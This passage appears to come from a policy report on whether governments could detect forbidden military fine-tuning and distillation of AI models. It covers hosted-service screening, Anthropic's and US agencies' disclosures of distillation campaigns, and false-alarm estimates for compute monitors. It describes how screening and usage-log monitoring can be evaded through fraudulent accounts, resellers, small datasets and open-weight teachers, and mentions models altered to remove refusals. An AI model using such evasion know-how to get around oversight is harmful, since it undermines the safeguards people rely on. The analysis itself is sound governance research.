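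They also warn that if only one country imposes strict rules, risky projects could move to places with less oversight. Small runs are more likely to move, because a customer who needs eight chips can rent them from many companies or buy a server, while few providers can supply 10,000 connected chips.

One proposal is an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that didn't apply the common rules. That threat would matter to a country that wanted to build large data centers, but much less to one whose cloud companies already had a few hundred GPUs and didn't need more.

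## What hosted fine-tuning services see

A company that rents out a server normally can't read its customers' training data, but a hosted fine-tuning service receives that data in order to train the model. The service also knows that training is taking place because the customer requested it, so it doesn't need power meters or workload classifiers to detect it. How much the service learns about a job's purpose depends on what the customer uploads, where the training program runs and who holds the finished model.

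### How a hosted job runs

In the simplest kind of job, the customer prepares a file of examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples but recommends starting with 50, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer uploads the file and picks a base model, and OpenAI trains a version of that model on the examples. OpenAI then tests the new model, keeps its weights, and gives the customer a model name to include in each request.

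The provider can read every example in a hosted fine-tuning job and has the customer's account and payment details. One person could read 50 examples in less than an hour, but a provider would have to screen a job with 100 million tokens automatically.

For reinforcement learning, the customer uploads prompts and a "grader", a rule that turns each answer into a score. The platform runs the rest of the training, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes nearly the same procedure. A grader can reveal the customer's aim more plainly than examples do, for instance if it awards points for naming the right type of tank. But some graders only check whether a number matches the one in the customer's file, which reveals very little.

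The provider may also learn about the model's purpose after training. If the customer uses the finished model through the provider's service, the provider receives real prompts, which can be better evidence of that purpose than the training examples. The provider gets no such evidence if the customer downloads an adapter and runs it elsewhere.

### Three services compared

OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its GPT-4.1 models, so anyone who wants to fine-tune one has to use OpenAI's service or a cloud partner's. OpenAI is closing its own service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. The GPT-4.1 models and customers' fine-tuned versions of them shut down on January 14, so a model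 trained on January 6 would normally be usable for about a week.

Microsoft is expanding fine-tuning on Foundry, its AI cloud platform. In May 2026 it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though with restricted access, and in June Microsoft (2026) announced a cheaper tier without hosting fees. Microsoft runs the training and can technically read the examples, but it does not pass customers' training data or prompts on to OpenAI or other model developers. A regulator who asked OpenAI for a list of everyone fine-tuning its models would therefore learn nothing about Microsoft's customers.

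Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, gives the customer much more control. According to the *Tinker* documentation, the customer writes the training loop, a short program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The program sends text to Thinking Machines with one of a few commands. One command calculates how the adapter should change, another makes the change, and a third generates text from the partly trained model. Tinker offers only LoRA, on open-weight models with 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters, and customers can download the trained weights.

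Thinking Machines still has to receive the text, because the training runs on its GPUs. But the text arrives throughout the run, so the company may not be able to screen the whole dataset before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the scoring program can stay on the customer's computer. Thinking Machines would then see the model's answers and the numbers that determine which ones to reinforce, but not the rule used to calculate those numbers.

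| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed | Closed and open-weight | Open-weight |
| Who runs the training loop | OpenAI | Microsoft | The customer |
| Form in which the provider gets the examples | A file, before training | A file, before training | Batches, during training |
| Can the provider see how the customer uses the model? | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for some customers | Not after a download |
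| Status in 2026 | Existing customers only, ending in January 2027 | Expanding in June | Active in November |

The evidence that Tinker was active in November is a listing on LLM Reference, a website that tracks AI models and last checked the service on November 23. Other large companies also offered fine-tuning in 2026. AWS's documentation lists three models for reinforcement fine-tuning, two of them open-weight. After OpenAI's announcement in May, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini on Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's.

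### Screening and its mistakes

Microsoft screens both the training data and the finished model for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 version of its documentation. If the automatic check of the data finds too much of any category, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the category. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and checks its answers for the same content. The customer can't deploy a model that fails.

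OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including violence, propaganda, and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. None of the categories concerns military use, so a model that writes accurate reports on the condition of an army's trucks would probably pass.

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right to review customers' data but don't oblige it to do so. The terms list OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful text, as a subcontractor. This suggests that Thinking Machines screens some customer text automatically, but the terms don't specify which text or what happens when the tool flags something.

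OpenAI's guide and Microsoft's pages on its safety checks don't give the number of jobs the companies have blocked. Most of the cases customers have described publicly are complaints about false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe, although OpenAI's own moderation tool flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer found that a dataset that had passed earlier now produced a model that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

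Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a more revealing case on Microsoft's support site. Ayala's organization needed violent examples to train a classifier, but Microsoft's check found 70 violent items in a data file and stopped the job. The check probably worked as designed. It looked for violent text and could not take into account why the customer needed it.

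*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) showed that screening training data also misses some harmful fine-tuning. The paper's AI auditor, which could question the finished model as well as examine the training data, caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Rules on weapons and restricted data

Usage policies cover more than automatic screening does. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the company's own Inkling models. It forbids using them to help create cyberweapons, or biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It has no rule against military use as such, but it forbids helping to plan "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Read literally, this would rule out using the models to plan artillery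 fire, and perhaps much ordinary police work.

The policy applies unless Thinking Machines has agreed otherwise in writing, so the company could exempt a defense ministry. The policy also doesn't cover other developers' models on Tinker, such as Kimi K2.5. Customers using those models must follow the developer's license and Tinker's general terms, which forbid illegal uses and anything Thinking Machines considers harmful.

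Tinker's general terms also forbid uploading data whose distribution the law restricts. This presumably covers classified documents, and the terms expressly include health and financial information. Of the two teams in the earlier example, the one with radiology reports might therefore break the rules, while the one with artillery manuals might not, since armies publish many of their manuals. (A business customer can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms.)

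### Access to the data afterwards

Even if a provider can read the training data, its staff may not be allowed to look at it, and the data may no longer exist when an investigator asks for it.

Microsoft keeps uploaded files encrypted in the customer's own part of its cloud, and the customer can delete them at any time. Customers can supply their own encryption key, but Microsoft's systems must still decrypt the data to train on it. Microsoft tests the finished model for safety, and the only result it logs is whether the customer may deploy the model. If the customer deletes the files, that log entry would show that the model was not too violent or hateful, but not what the model was for.

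Microsoft also monitors how customers use their models. If its software detects signs of abuse, authorized employees may read the flagged prompts and answers on secure computers, with a manager's approval. Some customers can get permission to opt out of this human review and the prompt storage that goes with it. A defense contractor or bank with a good commercial reason for secrecy might well qualify. Automated review may continue after a customer opts out, and Microsoft can restrict a customer's access if it finds severe or repeated abuse.

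Thinking Machines promises to use customers' data only to provide the service and comply with the law. It keeps the data only as long as it needs to for these purposes, and limits access to people who need it. It protects confidential information for five years after the contract ends. A departing customer normally has 30 days to download any remaining data, after which the company may delete it. AWS promises more generally that training data and customized models remain private, and it supports encryption keys.

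The authorities can still obtain data that a provider holds. Thinking Machines' terms allow disclosure when a law or court order requires it, but the company must warn the customer first if the law permits. The customer could then ask the company to destroy the data, though a court could forbid its destruction. A foreign inspector would probably need help from a government with authority over the company.

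### How well training data reveals purpose

Hosted fine-tuning is the only one of the four settings in which someone other than the person adapting the model routinely receives the data in readable form. In the other three, the data normally stays with whoever is adapting the model, or on a rented server whose owner doesn't look at it. Power readings might not distinguish the team with the radiology reports from the one with the artillery manuals, but on a hosted service, anyone who opened the two files could tell them apart within seconds.

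This evidence is weaker when military data looks like civilian data. Armies and trucking companies both need to translate documents, order spare parts and predict when engines will fail. A model trained to find vehicles in aerial photographs could count cars in parking lots or tanks in a field, and the customer might train it only on cars. Knowing who the customer is helps, because engine records are more suspicious when they come from a defense contractor, although the contractor may also make civilian aircraft.

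Later prompts could settle some of these cases. If the customer sends the vehicle-finding model thousands of pictures of military bases, the model's purpose is much clearer than it was during training. But the provider would see this only if the customer ran the model on the provider's service and the provider read the prompts.

The problem is more serious when the customer is the provider's own government. An American company may consider work for the US Army legitimate, or even patriotic, and a Chinese company may feel the same about the Chinese army. Microsoft has a separate cloud for US government customers, Azure Government, which also offers AI models. If a treaty restricted military fine-tuning, a provider might be under orders to keep its government's work secret, and it would lose a customer by reporting a violation. Other countries would therefore have little reason to trust its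 report that its own government had complied, though its records would be more credible evidence about customers it has no reason to protect.

### Whether a violator needs a hosted service

Thinking Machines' 2026 essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning is safer than publishing a model's weights and proposes it as an intermediate step before release. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider can monitor them, keep safeguards in place and cut off anyone who misuses it.

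This works only while the weights are unavailable elsewhere. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights in July 2026 and offered the model on Tinker at the same time, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A customer banned from Tinker could download Inkling and train it on a rented server. The same is true of the 22 open-weight models that the company offered in spring 2026, according to its *Model Lineup*. The essay treats the safety training of an open-weight model as something users can remove.

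A violator would need a hosted service to adapt a closed model, which gives providers some leverage. That leverage is limited because the closed models available for fine-tuning are old, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably better for most purposes. The GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI's remaining customers can fine-tune date from April 2025. GPT-5, which some Microsoft customers can fine-tune, is only a few months newer.

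Convenience is a stronger reason to use a hosted service. The setups described earlier for adapting Kimi K2.5 were either very slow or used hundreds of data-center GPUs. On Tinker, the customer needs only an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines advertises that customers can switch to a larger model by changing one piece of text in their code. The provider also handles hardware failures. Most companies would rather pay for this than hire engineers to run a cluster, and many lawful customers will probably stay even if providers screen their data more closely. davevoutila (2026) reports in a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions of those two models.

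A small group with little technical skill might accept the risk of using a hosted service, particularly if it doubts that anyone will read its data. A defense ministry with a secret project has much less reason to send its training data to an outside company, because it can afford its own server and probably already employs people who can run one.

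## Distillation and the usage logs it leaves

A defense ministry that trains a model on its own server can still use distillation, which means putting questions to a stronger model and training its own on the answers. If the stronger model runs on a company's machines, that company can log every request, wherever the training later takes place. Distillation can therefore leave evidence that chip registers and power meters don't provide. Several American AI companies say they have caught competitors distilling their models this way.

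### Collecting answers through an API

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send prompts to a model and receive the answers. To distill a model this way, a developer writes or collects prompts that cover the skills the student should learn, has a program send them to the teacher, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

In the original form of distillation, a student model learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each possible next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that APIs don't reveal enough information for this, so developers now train on the teacher's text alone. They especially want its step-by-step reasoning, which providers often hide or summarize. A teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement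 learning.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a well-documented example of distillation, which Reuters journalists found by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B.

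### A small training run and a long list of requests

If those examples averaged 2,000 tokens, the dataset had about 21.5 million tokens. One training pass over it would take 6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million, or about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is six to seven H100 GPU-hours. Collecting the answers would have taken at least 5,000 requests to OpenAI's servers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case, attributing 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models to Moonshot AI. Anthropic doesn't give their length, but Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies this range to a student with 32 billion active parameters, as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

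| | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Moonshot, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the teacher | About 5,000 | 3.4 million |
| Training tokens (estimated) | 21.5 million | 34–85 billion |
| Student's active parameters | 72 billion | 32 billion (assumed) |
| Compute for one pass | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.7–1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| H100 GPU-hours | 6–7 | 4,500–11,300 |

Even the second run would take less than a day on 512 GPUs and would fit easily within the US limit on rented chips. It would need only 0.2 to 0.5% of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. The real figure could be higher if Moonshot trained on the data several times, but it is probably lower, because the exchanges include prompts as well as answers and developers usually discard some of what they collect.

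The teacher model runs on its provider's chips, so a power meter at the data center training the student would not measure the teacher's computation. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks Chinese companies can access a banned API far more easily than they can smuggle in tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic's letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*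 identifies the skills targeted in that campaign.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding tasks, use of software tools |
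| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning |

Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the first three companies went through resellers. It identified them from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

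Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Logs can give a provider more time to investigate than power readings do, because collecting millions of answers may take weeks, while training on them may take less than a day.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood cites this report to support the claim that Google and other American companies have accused Chinese firms, but Google attributes the attempts it disrupted to researchers and private companies around the world.

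OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It also said it had detected new methods meant to get around its defenses.

All these companies have an interest in the matter because they compete with Chinese developers. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check whether it counted correctly or linked the accounts to the right companies. The logs also can't prove that anyone trained a model on the answers.

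Lambert doesn't dispute Anthropic's numbers but thinks some matter far more than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a new model and probably came from a small team. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges total an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the companies' complaint in a White House memo of April 23, 2026, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to CNAS (2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of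 the six companies' development strategy.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies list 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is common, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and the methods the companies used.

U.S. agencies consider the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The figure covers only the GPU-hours used to train V3 itself. A compute threshold would also leave out distilled data unless it included a distillation clause like the one New York dropped from its RAISE Act.

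The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and its reasoning model R1, but the American models they list include GPT-5, which came out well after the original V3 and R1. Models released that late could only have helped with updated versions. The agencies also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

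Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already discussed the issue with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

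### How much distillation helps

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures, and usage logs couldn't resolve the disagreement, because they don't show how much a student model improved.

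In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (writing as natolambert) gives technical reasons to side with the two insiders. Lambert explains that developers mainly use a teacher's answers early in post-training, with datasets of around a million prompts. The student then needs extensive reinforcement learning, for which it must generate its own answers. As this second stage has grown, distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 influenced Kimi K3, because the two models came out too close together.

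The disagreement affects what a monitor can detect. A company that wants to match the best American models still needs a lot of computing power after distillation, and monitors may be able to detect that later work from the company's chips. Someone who wants a model for one narrow job can often stop after distillation. Reuters likewise found that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

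### Signals in the logs

A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

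The number of requests from one account can be unremarkable. In the Alibaba case, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which one programmer could easily produce. Accounts that were open for only part of that time would have had a higher daily rate. The campaign stands out only when the provider adds the accounts together, and the provider first needs a reason to connect them.

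Payment and timing can provide that reason. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent synchronized requests. The US agencies also advise providers to look for similar registration details, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and subscriptions that produce far more traffic than their price suggests.

The content of requests can also suggest distillation. Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is useful for training another model but unusual in ordinary work. A sudden switch to a different model can be another sign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

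Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign that uses several companies' models. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The agencies want more of this cooperation, but as SecureWorld notes, they don't specify who would organize it or what legal protection the companies would have.

### Lawful customers with similar logs

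Many lawful customers also send large numbers of similar requests. A company comparing models may open a new account and run thousands of identically formatted test questions as fast as the service allows. A bank may send the same instruction with each of millions of customer complaints.

Producing synthetic data (training text written by a model) looks even more like distillation because it often is distillation. Lambert calls synthetic data perhaps the most useful method for improving models day to day. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, and 200 billion tokens is within the range estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax together. A provider therefore can't tell an accused company from an ordinary model developer by volume alone.

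The purpose may also depend on what the customer does with the answers after receiving them. A customer can use 10,000 answers to mathematics problems to measure how good the teacher is, and later use the same answers to train a student. The provider's log would be the same in both cases until the customer used the service for something else.

False names and shared payment details are better evidence, since a company testing a model normally has no reason to spread the work over hundreds of fraudulent accounts. But they mainly show that customers are evading the provider's rules. Someone in China who only wants help with programming may use the same reseller as a company that is distilling Claude. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A hospital that openly trained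 a small classifier on a model's answers with the provider's permission would show few of these signs.

Whether distillation breaks a provider's rules depends on the contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Google sells a distillation service but prohibits unauthorized distillation of Gemini. To enforce these terms, a provider needs to know whether the student model competes with its products. An arms-control inspector would instead want to know whether the model has a military use.

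Neither Anthropic nor Google gives a false-positive rate in its disclosure. Customers flagged by mistake might not notice, because the US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers of any changes. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing why.

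### Distillation that leaves little or no log

The published cases are the ones that providers caught, so they can't show what share of distillation goes unnoticed. They are also all large. Even the smallest, Google's, involved about 20 times as many prompts as the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project. Some highly capable models have been fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. On a busy commercial service, that many requests from one customer using no false accounts would probably look like normal use.

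A provider could notice a small training set if its content were alarming, but military projects don't always need alarming prompts. AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*, a summary of Reuters reporting, describes researchers who had GPT-3.5 summarize software code and then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely within military networks. OpenAI would have received requests to explain code, which programmers send all the time. In another case, researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a model that monitors social media.

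Developers can also reuse answers that someone else has collected. Lambert mentions OpenThoughts, a published dataset of reasoning examples that went into Olmo 3's training recipe. Training a new student on such a dataset adds nothing to the teacher's log. The site hosting the data may record the download, but anyone with a copy can share it privately. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that such reuse is part of distillation's appeal, because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

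If a developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own server, no other company receives the prompts or the answers. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, writes that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was legal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict similar use of their models. Generating the 21.5 million tokens in the Shanghai example with Kimi K2.5 would take about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or one GPU-hour at the speed assumed for training and perhaps several in practice.

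A developer may lose little quality by using an open-weight teacher. Lambert reports that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that open-model developers have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers. As open-weight models improve, fewer developers will need to query Claude or GPT for training data. A monitor would then have to look for evidence on the developer's own machines, where running the teacher would look like ordinary model use and training the student would look like any other small fine-tuning run.

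## How much lawful fine-tuning there is and how many false alarms it would cause

If a forbidden fine-tuning run looks like any other, the difficulty of finding it depends on how many others there are. Nobody knows how many adaptation runs take place in a month. The public evidence is mostly counts of models that people chose to share, plus a few figures from companies that sell fine-tuning.

### Shared models

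Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. In March 2025 the site had just over 1.5 million and was gaining more than 100,000 a month, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). AI World, which tracks the site, found that people had added more models in 2025 by August 27 than in all of 2024. It links the faster growth since 2024 to small fine-tuned models, which more people can make. Growth has not accelerated since then. The total rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 76,000 a month, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer review.

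Only some of these models come from adaptation runs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used uploaders' labels to reconstruct the family trees of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They found about 191,000 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, roughly one for every ten models. That count leaves out adapters, which most people now use to adapt models that generate text or images, and fine-tuned models whose uploaders didn't name the original. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million Hugging Face models in which 96% had at least one important label missing or wrong. In another study it cites, training data was disclosed for only 14% of 159,000 models.

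Counts of "derivatives" have the opposite fault, because they include many models made without further training. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM base model with 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized copies, which take some computing to make but no training. The list of 30 trending models in late October included four versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: the original and three that other people had compressed or modified to remove its refusals.

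Counts for Alibaba's Qwen models, the most popular base for derivatives, depend heavily on the definition. Hugging Face (2026) gave two totals in its spring review, the larger of which includes every model with a Qwen tag. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) compares the August count on Hugging Face with a much larger total for all platforms. Alibaba gave the all-platform total in an emailed statement, according to Fortune (2026). The latest count appears in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's fall review.

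| Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Qwen derivatives | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face, derivatives | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| March | Hugging Face, all models tagged Qwen | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face |
| August | Hugging Face, derivatives | 151,448 | CCPIT |
| August | All platforms | Over 300,000 | Fortune |
| December | Hugging Face, derivatives | Over 170,000 | 凤凰网 |

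The August figures suggest that about half of all Qwen derivatives are on platforms other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China. But Alibaba may define a derivative more broadly than Hugging Face does, and developers often upload the same model to both sites, so the difference of 150,000 derivatives doesn't mean there were 150,000 additional training runs.

According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or around 6,000 a month. Many of these are copies too. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same review, reports 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. That is about 19% of the August total.

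The site also contains many failed experiments and tests. By August, 85.6% of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. In September, AI agents created about one in seven new entries of all kinds, including datasets and small applications. These entries inflate the count for someone estimating how useful open models are. But an estimate of false alarms should include them and leave out only the copies, because a failed test uses a GPU in the same way as a successful run and would set off the same alarm.

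### Hosted services, businesses and private runs

Companies that sell fine-tuning rarely publish how many jobs they run. OpenAI wrote in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service since the previous August. Even 200,000 models in those eight months would average 25,000 a month from one company. Few of them appear in public lists, because customers can't download the weights. OpenAI's figure is now old, and the company is closing the service. Microsoft's more recent figure of trillions of tokens measures how much customers use their fine-tuned models, not how often they train them.

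Business surveys suggest that companies fine-tune only a minority of the models they use. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 and reported that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in production. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which mostly sells access to models without fine-tuning. The survey also doesn't show how many fine-tuning runs each model took. According to Hugging Face, over 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site, though a company can open one just to download models.

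All these sources miss private runs. Hospitals, banks and armies that fine-tune models on confidential data, such as patient records, have good reasons not to upload the results. People who do publish a model usually leave out most of the training runs behind it. One of the reinforcement learning studies discussed earlier included 324 separate runs for a single set of experiments. The number of adaptation runs could therefore be many times the number of fine-tuned models that can be counted, but no source gives a reliable multiplier.

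### A worked example with a million rented jobs

Assume that cloud customers run a million GPU jobs a month, that 100,000 of these are adaptation runs, and that 10 of the adaptation runs are forbidden. The figure of 100,000 is plausible given OpenAI's figure and the growth of Hugging Face, but it may be too low. The figure of 10 is a guess, since nobody has published an estimate of forbidden runs.

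A monitor checks every job with a classifier as good as the one that Rahman and Tajdari tested on GPU telemetry. It recognizes 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. The number of flags is

0.989 × 100,000 + 0.0306 × 900,000 = 98,900 + 27,540 = 126,440

About 9.9 of these flags mark forbidden runs, so a randomly chosen flag has about a 1 in 12,800 chance of marking one.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's flags were correct. That figure is higher than the one in the example for two reasons. First, well over half of the runs in their tests were training, compared with a tenth in the example, where only 78% of flags would be on training runs of any kind. Second, they counted a flag as correct if the run was training, while the investigator needs to find the ten runs that break a rule.

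The example also assumes one decision per job, but the error rates apply to 30-second windows. If errors occurred at random, a monitor that flagged any job with at least one suspicious window would flag about 98% of innocent hour-long jobs.

### Classifier errors and lawful training

Of the 126,000 false leads, about 27,500 are other work that the classifier mislabels as training. The remaining 98,900 or so are lawful adaptation runs that it correctly labels as training. A better classifier can reduce only the first group. A perfect one would still flag all 100,000 adaptation runs, and one flag in 10,000 would be a forbidden run, instead of one in 12,800.

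Reducing the second group requires knowing what the training is for. Suppose a second, automatic check reads the training data behind each flag, and that it recognizes 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Jobs | Flagged by the tested classifier | Flagged by a perfect classifier | Left after the tested classifier and a content check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden adaptation runs | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 8.9 |
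| Lawful adaptation runs | 99,990 | 98,890 | 99,990 | 989 |
| Other work | 900,000 | 27,540 | 0 | 275 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **126,440** | **100,000** | **1,273** |
| **One forbidden run in** | **100,000** | **12,800** | **10,000** | **140** |

The content check improves the odds about ninetyfold, while perfecting the classifier barely changes them. But the check requires access to the data, which a hosted fine-tuning service has and a company that rents out servers normally doesn't. Software would also have to read the files behind 126,000 jobs a month, nearly all of them lawful.

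A recall of 90% may be optimistic. The AI auditor built by Egler and colleagues detected only 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning at the same false-positive rate. At those rates, about one in 230 of the remaining flags would be a forbidden run, and the monitor would miss four or five of the ten forbidden runs. Military data that closely resembles civilian data could make the results even worse.

The result depends mostly on the ratio of forbidden to lawful adaptation runs. If there were 1,000 forbidden runs a month instead of ten, one in every 128 flags from the classifier alone would be a forbidden run. If there were ten times as many lawful jobs of every kind, it would be one in about 128,000. A tenfold error in the ratio changes the result about tenfold, and an error that large is quite possible given how little anyone knows about private runs.

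### Staff time

If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flag and has 150 hours a month for this work, checking 126,440 flags in a month takes about 420 reviewers. A government could afford that many. But each reviewer would see a forbidden run only about once every three and a half years, so they would have little chance to learn what one looks like.

Half an hour would also often be too short, because rental records don't show what the customer trained. A reviewer would have to contact the customer, ask for the data and judge whether the answer was truthful. At four hours per case, the same flags would require nearly 3,400 reviewers, who would question customers about more than 100,000 lawful jobs a month.

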